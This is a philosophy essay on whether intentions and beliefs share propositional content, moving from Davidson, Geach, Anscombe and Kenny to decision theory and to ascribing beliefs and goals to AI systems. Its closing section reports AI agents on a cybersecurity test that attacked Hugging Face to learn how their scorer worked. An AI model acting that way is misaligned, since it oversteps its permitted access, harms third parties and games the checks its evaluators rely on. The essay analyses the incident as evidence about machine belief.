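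Davidson had once hoped to explain acting with an intention as acting because of a desire and a belief, without positing a separate state of intending. But someone can intend to build a squirrel house and never do anything about it. To explain this "pure intending", Davidson began with desires. Suppose a cook adds sage to a stew to improve its taste. He wants "I improve the taste of the stew" to be true, but as a premise in his reasoning, that sentence leaves out his approval. "I want to improve the taste" reports his approval without expressing it. Davidson thought the natural way to express it was "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew".

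On this account, wanting to do something amounts to judging it desirable in some respect. Ann can judge that opening the window is desirable in that it lets in air, and undesirable in that it lets in pollen. She intends to open it when she judges unconditionally that opening it is desirable. Davidson added that what she intends must be consistent with her beliefs, so she can't intend what she thinks impossible.

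Although "desirable" seems to do the job here that Hare gave to "please", by Geach's test it contributes to the content of Ann's judgment and doesn't mark its mood. Ben can say "If it is desirable to open the window, somebody should move the plant" without favouring anything. Ann's intention and Ben's prediction are therefore both judgments, and they differ in predicate, not in mood. He judges that she will open the window, and she judges that it is desirable to open it.

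It also seems that Ben could make Ann's judgment. He might think it unconditionally desirable that she open the window, and that wouldn't make him intend anything. Davidson might say that only the agent can make the relevant kind of judgment. Hossein Khani, in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, reads the account as first-personal and as treating intention as an irreducible state. But if only Ann can make this kind of judgment, it seems to be a different attitude from ordinary judgment, even though it is also called judgment.

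Bratman's main objection is that people can choose between options they consider equally good. Suppose the office has two identical windows, and Ann wants to open only one. If intending to open a window is unconditionally judging that opening it is better than opening the other, she can't intend to open either. If it is judging only that opening it is at least as good, she intends to open each, although she knows she will open just one.

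Weakness of will is also a problem. At three o'clock, Ann opened the window while thinking that she ought to obey her doctor. On Davidson's account, she judged that, in light of everything she considered, it was better to keep the window shut, but she judged unconditionally that it was better to open it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, few philosophers have found this convincing, and it seems possible to do something while thinking, without qualification, that it would be better not to.

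### Believing as a practical attitude

One could instead try to explain belief in terms of a practical attitude. Marušić and Schwenkler move a little in this direction when they answer an objection by Sarah Paul. In her example, Anna Karenina decides to leave her lover but is far too weakly motivated even to try. She may seem to believe that she will leave him without intending to. Marušić and Schwenkler answer that Anna doesn't really believe it either, since she wouldn't say it to him and doesn't plan around it. If that is right, what people believe depends partly on their motivation.

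Mark Schroeder's *Being For* (2008) contains a complete reduction of this kind. Its main aim, according to Schroeder's *Synopsis of Being For* (2009), is to take the core ideas of expressivism as far as they can go. Expressivists think that a sentence such as "Stealing is wrong" expresses a practical attitude and doesn't describe anything, so they have to explain how such sentences can contradict one another. Disapproving of stealing seems to conflict with tolerating it, but these are different attitudes to the same thing. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Being For*, Schroeder finds it unclear what this sort of conflict is, or whether it exists. Conflict between two beliefs is more familiar, because it involves the same attitude to incompatible contents.

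Schroeder uses a single attitude, *being for*, and distinguishes states of mind by what people are for. To believe that p is to be for *proceeding as if p*, which roughly means treating p as settled when deciding what to do.

Schroeder writes about moral language, but one can extend the scheme to Ann's judgment and intention. When she judges that she will open the window, she is for proceeding as if she will open it. When she intends to open it, she is for opening it. Both attitudes are directed at things to do, as Hornsby thought intentions were. The proposition that Ann opens the window occurs only in the judgment, after "as if". Both attitudes consist in being for something, and what was a difference in mood is now a difference in content.

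This extension handles the pollen case better than strong cognitivism does. Ann can be for keeping the window shut and also for proceeding as if she will open it, perhaps by taking an allergy tablet, without contradicting herself. But she can be for something without having settled on it, so the extension needs something more to distinguish intending from wanting.

The account of belief also has problems. If one of the panes is cracked, Ann may think it best to proceed as if it will break, although she believes that it will probably hold. Schroeder could reply that believing something is being for treating it as settled in general, not just as a precaution. *Against Being For* (2022) argues that expressivists need a theory of belief like Schroeder's, but that his fails. Another problem is that proceeding as if the pane will break already requires Ann to represent it as breaking, so being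 for can't be what joins the predicate to the subject.

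## Whether denial and inference work the same way in both

The idea that Ann can judge and intend the same proposition fits denial fairly well but inference less well. If the content is shared, one would expect "not" to work the same way in both attitudes. One might also expect that when one proposition follows from another, this affects what she should intend in the same way as what she should believe. The poorer fit with inference may come from the attitudes rather than their contents.

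### Opposite contents and opposite attitudes

When Ben thinks that the window isn't open, he might be accepting the negative proposition that it isn't open or rejecting the positive proposition that it is. Geach preferred the first description. He observed that when Christians and Muslims have called each other unbelievers, the two sides have held opposed beliefs, and neither has been engaged in a rival activity of unbelieving. Desire and aversion, by contrast, are themselves opposite attitudes, as are love and hate. If Ann loves the smell of fresh paint and Frank hates it, they have opposite attitudes to the same smell.

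Geach's argument about belief turns on inferences like this one:

1. If Ann has not opened the window, the room is stuffy.
2. Ann has not opened the window.
3. So the room is stuffy.

Ben rejects nothing in the first line, which was already a difficulty for Martin's account of negation. If the second line expressed a special act of rejecting the thought that she has opened it, the inference would have a different form from every other modus ponens, and logic would need a separate rule for it. Geach called this a "futile complication".

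In the late nineteenth century, Franz Brentano had defended the opposite view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brentano's Theory of Judgement* (2000), he thought that someone who affirms that there are red trees, someone who denies it and someone who wonders about it all have the same object in mind. The first accepts it, the second rejects it, and the third only has what Brentano called a *presentation* of it. Kriegel explains in *Belief-that and Belief-in* that Brentano divided emotion and the will in the same way, into love and hate. Judging presents something as true or false, and loving or hating presents it as good or bad. Both depend on a presentation, which does not itself present the thing as true, false, good or bad.

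Brentano believed that judging and willing share a neutral element. This element is an object, such as a red tree, which a person can have in mind without joining a predicate to a subject.

Brentano could reply that Geach's argument concerns only how people put their judgments into words. This reply has some force, since a person can presumably dismiss a suggestion without first framing its negation. But Brentano also needed negation inside contents. In Kriegel's example, he would paraphrase "All dogs are cute" as a denial that there is a non-cute dog. The "non-" is part of what he denies, so it doesn't express the denial itself. (Brentano later gave up negative properties and revised the theory.) Once people can negate part of a content, logic has little need for a separate act of rejection.

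Geach (1978), in *Intentionality of thought versus intentionality of desire*, returned to the contrast through Brentano's contemporary J. E. McTaggart. McTaggart also held that judgments are opposed through their contents, whereas love and hate are opposed as attitudes. He thought that emotions merely colour a thought and have an object only because the thought has one. Geach found this view attractively simple, but he thought McTaggart's own claim that we feel emotions towards things *in respect of* their characteristics gave serious grounds for rejecting it. Ann may love the open window for the air and hate it for the pollen, and it isn't obvious how a single thought of the open window, coloured by both emotions, could keep the two respects apart.

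Geach's contrast separates believing from wanting, but intending seems to belong with believing. Ann can want to open the window and also be averse to opening it without being confused. She would be confused if she intended to open it at noon and also intended not to, because she couldn't do both. Intending also has no opposite in the way desire has aversion. If Ann decides against opening the window, she still has an intention, which is not to open it.

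With either attitude, "not" can apply to the attitude or to what the attitude is about:

| Ann's state | What "not" applies to | What would put her in the wrong or frustrate her |
|---|---|---|
| She judges that she will not open the window | What she judges | She opens it |
| She does not judge that she will open it | Her judging | Nothing, since she may have no opinion |
| She intends not to open the window | What she intends | She opens it |
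| She does not intend to open it | Her intending | Nothing, since she may be undecided |

We would expect this pattern if judging and intending shared a proposition that Ann could negate. It isn't proof, because infinitives also take "not". Someone who thinks Ann intends an action rather than a proposition can still say she intends *not to open the window*. Calling this an action is a little odd, but people certainly intend omissions.

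The two halves of the table differ in one way. Exactly one of the two opposed judgments is true, since Ann either will open the window or won't, but it may not be true that exactly one of two opposed intentions is worth having. If it makes no difference whether her chair faces the door, she has no reason to intend that it should or that it shouldn't. But this difference concerns what makes an intention good. Exactly one of the two intentions would be fulfilled, just as exactly one of the judgments is true.

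### Yes to health, no to sickness

The comparison between denial in thought and its practical counterpart goes back to Aristotle, who says in book VI, chapter 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that pursuit and avoidance are in desire what affirmation and denial are in thought. He infers that a good choice requires a true claim, a correct desire, and, in Pakaluk's translation in *The Great Question of Practical Truth, and a Diminutive Answer*, "that the things affirmed be the same as those pursued". This looks like a very early statement of the idea that thought and will share a content.

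Anscombe explained the comparison in *Practical Truth* (1993). Predicating something of an object is equivalent to rejecting the contrary negation, just as p is equivalent to not-not-p. Similarly, she thought, pursuing something amounts to wilfully rejecting not having it. A person who pursues health says "yes" to possible health and "no" to prospective sickness. She stressed that Aristotle was comparing affirmation with pursuit and flight, which are things people do, not with feelings of attraction and repulsion. He also had in mind adults who can make decisions, not children or animals.

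This supports the suggestion that the practical counterpart of judging is intending, not wanting. But Anscombe's claim that avoiding avoidance is equivalent to seeking to have something is doubtful, because Ann can resolve not to avoid Frank at a party without seeking him out. Anscombe's other formulation is better because it puts the negation in the outcome. If Ann refuses to go without fresh air, she is seeking fresh air.

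In a footnote, Anscombe added that the predication Aristotle had in mind must be *assertive*, or the comparison with pursuit would not be apt. People also predicate in if-clauses, without affirming anything, but someone who pursues health is committed to getting it, so the corresponding act of thought must involve commitment too.

The footnote is a problem for anyone who cites Aristotle in support of neutral predication. Pursuit corresponds to the whole act of judging, rather than to a part that a person could also perform while merely supposing something, so removing the assertion to find a neutral act also removes what made judging comparable to pursuing. The comparison would suit Hanks just as well, since he thinks that the joining in a simple judgment is already committed. Still, Anscombe would hardly have needed the word "assertive" if she had thought that all predication was assertive.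 Two committed acts might also resemble each other because each adds a commitment to the same neutral thought.

Aristotle's requirement that thought and desire concern the same things also doesn't show that those things are propositions. Anscombe said that thinking must name what desire pursues, and her examples of such names, which include "getting wealth", "paying bills" and "doing well", describe actions. When someone carries out a sound decision, the descriptions become true of what he does, and she called the truth he produces *practical truth*. A clever thief may succeed in everything he sets out to do, but he also believes that he is doing well, and that description is false. Pakaluk thinks Aristotle meant only that practical truths are true claims made by someone whose thinking aims at action. On both interpretations, truth belongs to a claim or description, and the desire might still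 be directed only at the action described.

### Posting the letter or burning it

In 1941, the Danish philosopher Alf Ross pointed out a problem with applying ordinary logic to commands. "Ann posts the letter" entails "Ann posts the letter or burns it". If commands had the same logic, "Post the letter!" would entail "Post the letter or burn it!", which seems absurd. The same problem arises with obligations. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) traces it to the assumption that a person ought to do whatever follows from what she ought to do. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners* (2026) gives the example of inferring an obligation to tell the truth or lie from an obligation to tell the truth.

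Ross's example is a little distracting, because burning the letter prevents Ann from posting it and is worse than leaving it on the desk. *A semantics for obligations* (2008) gives a better example with two unrelated obligations, to post the letter and to water the plants. Under the same assumption, the obligation to post the letter implies an obligation to *post the letter or not to water the plants*, which is nonsense. The word "or" doesn't cause the problem, since it is reasonable to say that a witness to an accident ought to call an ambulance or give first aid.

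One could insist that Ross's inference is valid and only sounds bad. If Ben knows that Ann posted the letter, it would be odd for him to say "She posted it or burned it", because this suggests that he doesn't know which she did. "Post it or burn it!" similarly suggests that Ann may choose. Apart from these suggestions, the commands are related just as the statements are, since any way of fulfilling "Post it!" also fulfils "Post it or burn it!"

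This defence is right about what fulfils the commands, but it doesn't explain why nobody would reason in this way about what to do. *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* (2004) gives the example of a traveller who decides to go to Paris by train. It follows that she will go to Paris. If she can get there only by train or plane, it then follows that she will go by train or plane. Each step is fine if she is working out what will happen. As practical reasoning, the sequence is useless, because it undoes a decision she has already made. When people work out what to do, they more often start with going to Paris and end with taking the train.

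Inferring one part of an "and" sentence from the whole can also go wrong. "Lean out and hold on to the frame" may be good advice to someone cleaning the window, but "Lean out" alone may be terrible advice if she is likely to do so without holding on.

### Kenny's reversed logic

*The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small 2022) sets out Kenny's proposal, from "Practical Inference" (1966), that practical reasoning has its own logic, which runs in the opposite direction from deduction. Kenny called the objectives and conclusions of practical reasoning *fiats*. They specify how things are to be, unlike statements, which purport to describe how things are. We can write "p!" for the fiat that describes the same thing as the statement p.

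The rules for reasoning with statements are supposed to stop us from moving from truths to falsehoods. Kenny thought that the rules for fiats should stop us from moving from a plan that satisfies our desires to one that doesn't. They should therefore preserve *satisfactoriness* instead of truth. His basic rule was this:

If q follows from p, then one may infer p! from q!.

In the letter example, "I post the letter or burn it" follows from "I post the letter". The rule therefore lets one move from "I am to post the letter or burn it" to "I am to post the letter", but not back. This is the right result. If doing either would satisfy me, then posting the letter will. But if I want the letter posted, a plan that I could carry out by burning it may not satisfy me.

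Practical reasoning usually involves beliefs as well, and Kenny's rule allows for them. Ann might reason like this:

- *Objective*: the room is to be cooler.
- *Belief*: if I open the window, the room will be cooler.
- *Conclusion*: I am to open the window.

To test this, we ask whether the objective would follow if Ann acted on the conclusion. It would, because "I open the window" and her belief together entail "The room will be cooler". Arguing from "The room is cooler" to "Ann has opened the window" would be a fallacy, since the fan might have cooled the room. But Ann's plan isn't flawed just because she could have used the fan. People often choose one sufficient means among several, and it would be strange to call all of this reasoning invalid.

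Small describes three objections that Anscombe made. One is that Kenny's logic leaves out reasoning to a *necessary* means. Suppose Ann is to open the window and believes that she will open it only if she moves the plant. Concluding that she is to move the plant seems as secure as practical reasoning can be. But Kenny's rule would allow this only if opening the window followed from moving the plant, together with her belief. It doesn't follow, because she could move the plant and then sit down again.

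Another objection is that the rule allows a reasoner to add anything she likes to her plan. "I open the window and shred the accounts" entails "I open the window", so Ann could infer from her objective of opening the window that she is to open it and shred the accounts. We could block this by adding the objective that the accounts survive, but then adding a premise would make a valid inference invalid, which never happens in deduction. Kenny later conceded that his logic needed to be supplemented by a logic of the description of action. Otherwise, he wrote, it would be a "wish-fulfilment logic ensnaring Midases" (quoted in *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference*). Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, which left him unable to eat.

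Anscombe's most important objection was that a separate logic is unnecessary. In her example, if certain substances are in the soil, plants will take them up, and if plants take them up, they will grow spectacularly. An observer who finds the substances in the soil can conclude that there will be spectacular growth. A gardener who wants spectacular growth can reason from the same two conditionals to putting the substances in the soil. Small compares this to the road between Thebes and Athens, which is the same road in both directions. Geach, who published a comment on Kenny's paper in the same issue of *Analysis*, had already made a similar complaint about a logic with a separate sign for rejection.

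Anscombe's example supports a shared content. The gardener can reason from growth back to the soil only if her conditionals concern the growth she wants, and conditionals connect propositions. Aune, in *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, also thinks that practical deduction needs only the principles that govern assertions. Small resists this conclusion, arguing that the conditional premises of practical reasoning are practical thoughts, which draw on the agent's own perception and skill. Ann's thought that she can open the window by pushing *here* may be of this kind. But she might also learn from Ben that opening the window will cool the room, and plan accordingly. It is hard to see how she could do this if what he asserted were not among her premises.

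### The filling and the pain

Even if there is only one logic, it can't by itself determine what people should intend. The computer scientists Cohen and Levesque described a patient who has never heard of anaesthetics. She intends to have her tooth filled and believes that this will hurt. She should therefore believe that she will be in pain, but she doesn't intend to be in pain, and it would be perverse to tell her that she should. If the filling turned out to be painless, she would be delighted, and she would still have done what she intended.

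Compare the conditionals in this case and the case of the plant:

- If Ann opens the window, she will have moved the plant.
- If the patient has her tooth filled, she will be in pain.

In ordinary logic these have the same form, since each person intends what the if-clause describes and believes the conditional. Yet Ann should intend to move the plant, because moving it helps her to open the window. The patient needn't intend to be in pain, because the pain, like the scattering of Ann's papers, is only a side effect. Small points out that a necessary step is a means only if it is sufficient for the end or belongs to a set of steps that is sufficient. There is no point in starting the car to drive to work if the garage door won't open. The rules for intending therefore have to take account of what helps to bring about what, which "if" doesn't express.

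Intentions are more like beliefs when it comes to consistency. In "Two Faces of Intention" (1984), Bratman imagined an ambidextrous man playing two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game, he tries to guide a missile into a target. The games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, and if he is about to hit both, they shut down. He knows this, but each target is so hard to hit that he does best to try for both. He hits the first target, as he was trying to do, and seems to hit it intentionally.

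If he also *intended* to hit the first target, he must have intended to hit the second as well, since he was trying for both in the same way. He would then have had two intentions he knew he couldn't carry out together, which breaks Bratman's requirement that a person's intentions fit into one consistent plan. But playing both games wasn't irrational. Bratman concluded that the man intended to hit neither target, and that people can do something intentionally without intending to do that very thing. One could instead give up the requirement that intentions be jointly achievable, but then it would be hard to see how intentions could help people coordinate what they do.

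The requirement applies to intentions much as it does to beliefs. The man also shouldn't believe both that he will hit the first target and that he will hit the second. But he can *want* to hit each of them without being irrational. His intentions conflict with his belief because he can't hit the first target, hit the second and be right that he won't hit both. This is simplest to explain if the contents of two intentions and a belief can be inconsistent in the ordinary way.

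The dentist case and Ross's paradox show that judging and intending obey different rules, but not that they have different contents. Suppose Ben is sure that if Ann has opened the window, the room is cooler. If he believes that she has opened it, he should believe that the room is cooler. If he doubts that the room is cooler, he should doubt that she has opened it. Doubt passes from the consequent to the antecedent, as satisfactoriness does in Kenny's logic, but nobody concludes that the objects of doubt aren't propositions. Similarly, the patient can hope that the dentist will fill her tooth without hoping for the pain, although the first hope is as plainly about a proposition as any attitude is. So inference runs in different directions for different attitudes, even when their contents are of the same kind.

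### If it rains

Ann decides that if it rains, she will shut the window. She hasn't yet decided to shut it, and she may have no opinion about whether it will rain. When she feels the first drops, she concludes that she is to shut the window. *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* treats inferences of this form as secure. Given that it is raining, to shut the window *if it rains* is to shut the window. It may still be wiser to abandon the plan than to draw the conclusion, as in the paper's example, "We will destroy your cities if you try to destroy ours." But someone can also give up a conditional belief when he sees what it implies.

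Ann's inference works only if the rain in her plan is the same thing she judges to be happening when she feels the drops. Otherwise she would be equivocating, just as Ben would be if his ordinary modus ponens had the same mismatch. So one half of her plan is a proposition. The other half, shutting the window, must be a proposition too if the word "if" can connect only contents of the same kind.

Castañeda could deny that "if" is restricted in this way. On his view, Ann endorses a practition with a proposition as its condition, roughly "If it rains, I to shut the window". Her inference requires only that the second half of the plan be the same as her conclusion, and both are "I to shut the window". Neither has to be true or false. English usage seems to support him, since people say "If it rains, shut the window!" and nobody is puzzled by the mix of moods.

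Hanks could similarly say that "if" cancels the judgment that it is raining, and that Ann's commitment to shutting the window takes effect only when she actually makes that judgment. He would then have to explain how judging that it is raining can bring a practical commitment into effect, which is harder than explaining why one judgment leads to another. Or he could say that Ann performs a single act of committing herself on a condition, but then joining herself to shutting the window would no longer be enough to commit her.

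Such replies are harder to give when the same action occurs in two of Ann's plans. Suppose she has also decided that if she shuts the window, she will turn on the fan. Shutting the window is something to do in her first plan but a condition in her second, so Castañeda must treat it as a practition in the first and a proposition in the second. Yet if it rains and she carries out both plans, she will certainly turn on the fan. Someone who believes in shared content can explain this by linking the two conditionals in the ordinary way. Castañeda again needs a principle to connect practitions with propositions, here that Ann carries out "I to shut the window" exactly when "I shut the window" is true. Hanks needs a similar principle to connect the two ways of joining Ann to shutting the window.

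That principle is hard to deny, so adding it is only a small drawback. The example also shows only what will happen if Ann carries out her plans, not what she should intend. If she doubts that the swollen frame will close, she should intend to turn on the fan if she manages to shut the window, not simply if it rains. Castañeda can accept all of this, because a content that is fulfilled exactly when some proposition is true need not be that proposition.

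## Ascribing beliefs and goals to AI systems from design and behaviour

An engineer who wants a machine to plan as Ann does must choose a notation for its beliefs and goals, and some notations seem to presuppose one side of the dispute about content. In *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque apply different operators to the same propositions. Suppose Ann's office installs a system, S, that opens and closes the window. In their logic, (BEL S p) means that p is true in every possible world compatible with what S believes, and (GOAL S p) means that p is true in every world compatible with what S has chosen. In both formulas, p may be the proposition that the window is open.

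Cohen and Levesque defined intention in terms of these operators. S has a *persistent goal* that the window be open if S believes that the window isn't open, has chosen that it will be, and won't drop this choice until S believes that the window is open or never will be. S intends an action if S has a persistent goal of having done it right after believing that S was about to do it. The requirement of prior belief excludes accidents like Ann's elbow knocking the window open. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff soon gave intention its own basic operator, and computer scientists call logics of this family *belief-desire-intention* logics.

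These logics resemble the view that one neutral content can occur under several moods, but they don't show that the view is true. Cohen and Levesque's logic treats p only as the set of worlds in which it is true, so it doesn't represent how a thinker joins a predicate to a subject. Their logic also rules out the pollen case. It selects the chosen worlds from among the believed ones, so if Ann believes she will open the window, she opens it in every world she can choose and can't have the goal of keeping it shut. This rule is sensible for a machine that has to plan around what it expects, but people don't always follow it.

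Programs based on these ideas don't fit a single philosophical view either. In AgentSpeak, a programming language that Rao described in 1996, "open(window)" can be a belief and "!open(window)" is the goal of making it true, so the "!" looks just like a mood sign in front of a shared content. But an intention in AgentSpeak is a stack of partly completed plans, whose steps include actions such as pushing the sash. These actions are neither true nor false, and Hornsby could recognise them as things to do.

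*Active inference*, a framework developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, treats preferences as probabilities, as if the system predicted that it would get what it prefers. Suppose S assigns a preferred probability of 0.9 to the window being open at noon. It expects the window to be open with probability 0.1 if it waits and 0.8 if it pushes the sash. S chooses the action whose expected outcomes are closest to the preferred ones. The usual measure of this gap, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about 1.76 for waiting and 0.04 for pushing, so S pushes. The full theory adds a term for how ambiguous the system's observations will be, which is zero if S can plainly see whether the window is open.

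This is close to Velleman's idea that intentions are expectations that bring about their own fulfilment. But S has two sets of probabilities that behave differently. If the motor burns out, S will expect the window to stay shut, but the preferred probability will stay at 0.9. If both were beliefs in the same sense, they would contradict each other. An engineer could also take the logarithm of each preferred probability and call it a utility. Nobody would then be tempted to call S's preferences predictions, yet S would choose exactly as before, by maximising expected utility plus a bonus for keeping outcomes varied.

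### Treating a system as a believer

Developers train language models to predict text and then usually train them further to act as helpful assistants, but this training doesn't label any part of a model as a belief or a goal. To ascribe beliefs and goals to a model, we have to rely on its behaviour or, as Chalmers proposes, look for attitudes in its internal workings. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that even the study of internal workings has to be grounded in behaviour.

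Daniel Dennett and Davidson defended *interpretationism*, the view that to have certain beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that an interpreter can make sense of as rational given those beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Dennett's claim that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by ascribing beliefs and desires to it "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". It applies the idea to a language agent, a program that uses a language model to decide what to do. The agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agent was disposed to act in ways that would tend to make the party a success, given what it had observed. For an interpretationist, this disposition supports ascribing a desire to the agent.

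Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that the view lets very simple creatures have attitudes and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. It also doesn't require beliefs to have any particular internal counterpart.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied interpretationism to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They say that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Beckmann and Butlin explain in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that such an interpretation should be powerful and easy to use as well as accurate. Someone who ascribed a new desire to S every time it moved the window could fit all its past actions but would not predict any future ones.

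These criteria also affect *what* has the beliefs. A single model takes part in vast numbers of conversations and behaves very differently across them. Goldstein and Lederman conclude that no one set of beliefs and desires adequately predicts the behaviour of the bare model. A set of beliefs and desires may better predict how the model behaves in a single conversation, but dividing its behaviour too finely would make the interpretation trivial again.

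People may ascribe minds too readily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic experiment in which people watched simple geometric figures move and saw pursuit, conflict and escape. An interpretationist can reply that we should judge the ascription by whether it predicts what the figures will do next, and that in a short film it soon stops doing so. That seems a good reply, but it implies that a few striking conversations with a language model are very little evidence that it has beliefs or goals.

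Even a successful interpretation doesn't settle what the contents of attitudes are. An interpreter could report S's goals with that-clauses, infinitives or Castañeda's practitions and still predict the same movements of the window. To see what a shared content would contribute, we need a more exact account of how beliefs and desires together determine choices.

### Acts, states and propositions

Decision theory provides two such accounts. In Leonard Savage's 1954 version, an *act* is a rule that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. Suppose Ann's window frame may be free or stuck. Pushing it leads to fresh air if it is free and a sore shoulder if it is stuck, while sitting still leads to a stuffy room either way. The theory assigns probabilities to the states and utilities to the consequences. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its consequences, weighted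 by the probabilities of the states. The theory assigns no probability to Ann's opening the window, because she chooses it.

Richard Jeffrey removed these divisions in 1965. As *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains, in his theory acts, states and consequences are all propositions, and any of them can have both a probability and a *desirability*. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true if she pleases. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by each world's probability given that proposition. In the pollen case, Ann can give "I open the window" a high probability and a low desirability.

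Jeffrey's theory therefore fits the idea of a shared content very well, and Davidson used it in his later account of interpretation. But desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, so it is closer to wanting than to intending. Some decision theorists, including Isaac Levi, also deny that a person can assign probabilities to her own options while she is still choosing between them. If they are right, the same proposition can't be the content of both a judgment and an intention from the point of view of someone who is still choosing.

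### Three worlds

Suppose the afternoon could go three ways: S opens the window and only clean air comes in, the window stays shut, or S opens it and pollen comes in. We observe S's preferences between propositions about these outcomes, and want to infer from them what S believes and wants.

On one interpretation, the three worlds each have probability 1/3, and their desirabilities are 1, 0 and −1. On another, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the desirabilities are 2/3, 0 and −2. The table shows how desirable each possible proposition is on the two interpretations.

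| What is true | Desirability if the worlds are equally likely | Desirability if clean air is likeliest |
|---|---|---|
| Clean air comes in | 1 | 2/3 |
| No pollen comes in | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| The window opens | 0 | 0 |
| The window stays shut | 0 | 0 |
| One of the three happens | 0 | 0 |
| No clean air comes in | −1/2 | −2/3 |
| Pollen comes in | −1 | −2 |

For example, "No pollen comes in" is true in the clean-air world and in the world where the window stays shut. On the second interpretation, its desirability is (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 0) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 2/5.

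The two interpretations assign different numbers but rank the propositions in the same order, so an observer who knew every preference S had among these propositions still couldn't tell which interpretation was right. Yet they describe quite different systems. On the first, S thinks opening the window is as likely to let in pollen as clean air, and it dislikes pollen as much as it likes clean air. On the second, S thinks opening the window has only a one in four chance of letting in pollen, but it dislikes pollen three times as much as it likes clean air.

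To get from the first interpretation to the second, we multiply each world's probability by one plus half its desirability and divide its desirability by the same amount, so the product of the two stays the same. The same rule works for every proposition in the table and never reverses their order. Such alternative interpretations also exist in larger examples. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) notes that the classic ways of representing preferences by expected utility all allow more than one representation, although in each the alternatives are related by fairly simple transformations. In Jeffrey's theory, unlike Savage's, the transformation can change the probabilities too.

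So even if S's beliefs and goals have the same propositional contents, this doesn't settle which part of its behaviour is due to belief and which to desire. Savage could separate them by considering bets. If Ann prefers a bet that pays £10 if it rains to one that pays £10 if it snows, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. But this inference only works if £10 is worth the same to her in either case. If she would enjoy the money less in the snow, that alone might explain her preference. Savage's theory avoids the ambiguity by assuming that the value of a prize doesn't depend on the state in which someone wins it.

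### What else could separate belief from desire

Watching S learn something doesn't by itself decide between the two interpretations. Suppose S learns that the window is open. On the first interpretation, S now gives clean air and pollen probabilities of 1/2 each, and on the second, 3/4 and 1/4. On both, S still ranks clean air first, the open question of which came in second, and pollen last.

We could better distinguish the two interpretations by asking S whether clean air is more likely than the window's staying shut. It should answer "no" on the first interpretation and "yes" on the second. We could also offer S a bet that gains one point if clean air comes in, loses two if pollen does, and is void if the window stays shut. If S cares only about the points, and not about air or pollen, it should refuse on the first interpretation, because once the window is open the bet loses half a point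 on average. It should accept on the second, where the bet gains a quarter of a point.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used both kinds of evidence. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they used 16 prompts, asking the model how likely something was in three of them and asking for a decision in the other 13.

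Many of the decisions came with instructions that specified the goal. A prompt might tell the model to act if the probability was above one third, state that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that gained two points or lost one. An agent that cared only about the average payoff would act above the same probability in all three cases. With the goal held fixed, the point at which the model switches between decisions is evidence about what it believes.

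Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one hidden number per case, treated as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. It predicted them well for highly capable models, with scores mostly between 0.8 and 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predictions also worked for ways of framing the decision, and for subject areas, that they hadn't used to fit the statistical model. Predictions were worse for weaker models, which often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the choice as a bet.

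That last result is another case of the three-world problem, since a reluctance to bet might come from a lower degree of belief or from a dislike of risk. Smolin and Wilder mention risk aversion as a possible explanation. Their method sets the scale of belief partly by assumption, because they require the hidden number to equal the probability that the model reports on average. This assumption is reasonable when the reports, the instructed payoffs and the decisions all agree, as they nearly did in the strongest model, but it is much less secure when they don't.

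The experiment also provides better evidence about belief than about desire, because the prompts supplied the goals. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a test for goals that models might have on their own. When asked to compare pairs of outcomes, language models report preferring some to others, such as more lives saved. If those reports reflected goals that guide behaviour, a model should try harder when good work would bring about an outcome it prefers. The quality of the models' output changed when the prompt urged effort, assigned a role or hinted at harm, but not when it offered a chance of an outcome they had said they preferred.

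This is some evidence that the reported preferences didn't guide those models' behaviour. But the models may have doubted that anything real depended on their answers. In that case, they could have had the goal without believing that effort would serve it. Ruling this out would require separate evidence that they believed the offer.

### The agents and the scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the test. METR contrasts this motive with stealing answer keys and with looking for legitimate solutions. An agent with any of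 these goals might have had a reason to search Hugging Face's systems, so investigators couldn't tell from the attack alone which goal the agents had.

METR's case depends heavily on what the agents believed. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended because of unnoticed faults in the test. They were already very confident of this, so they had little reason to look for legitimate solutions. Agents had also worked out how to produce the answers the scorer expected, but they thought it would check *how* they had got those answers and disqualify any obtained in the wrong way. Given this belief, an answer key would have been of little use to them, while information about the scorer would have been valuable.

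The agents' belief was false. METR's understanding is that OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the answers. Someone who assumed the agents knew this might reasonably conclude that they wanted something other than a passing score. But if they believed the check existed, their behaviour fits the ordinary goal of passing, with learning about the scorer as a means. The agents' recorded reasoning and messages to one another favour the second interpretation, because in them the agents discussed the supposed check at length.

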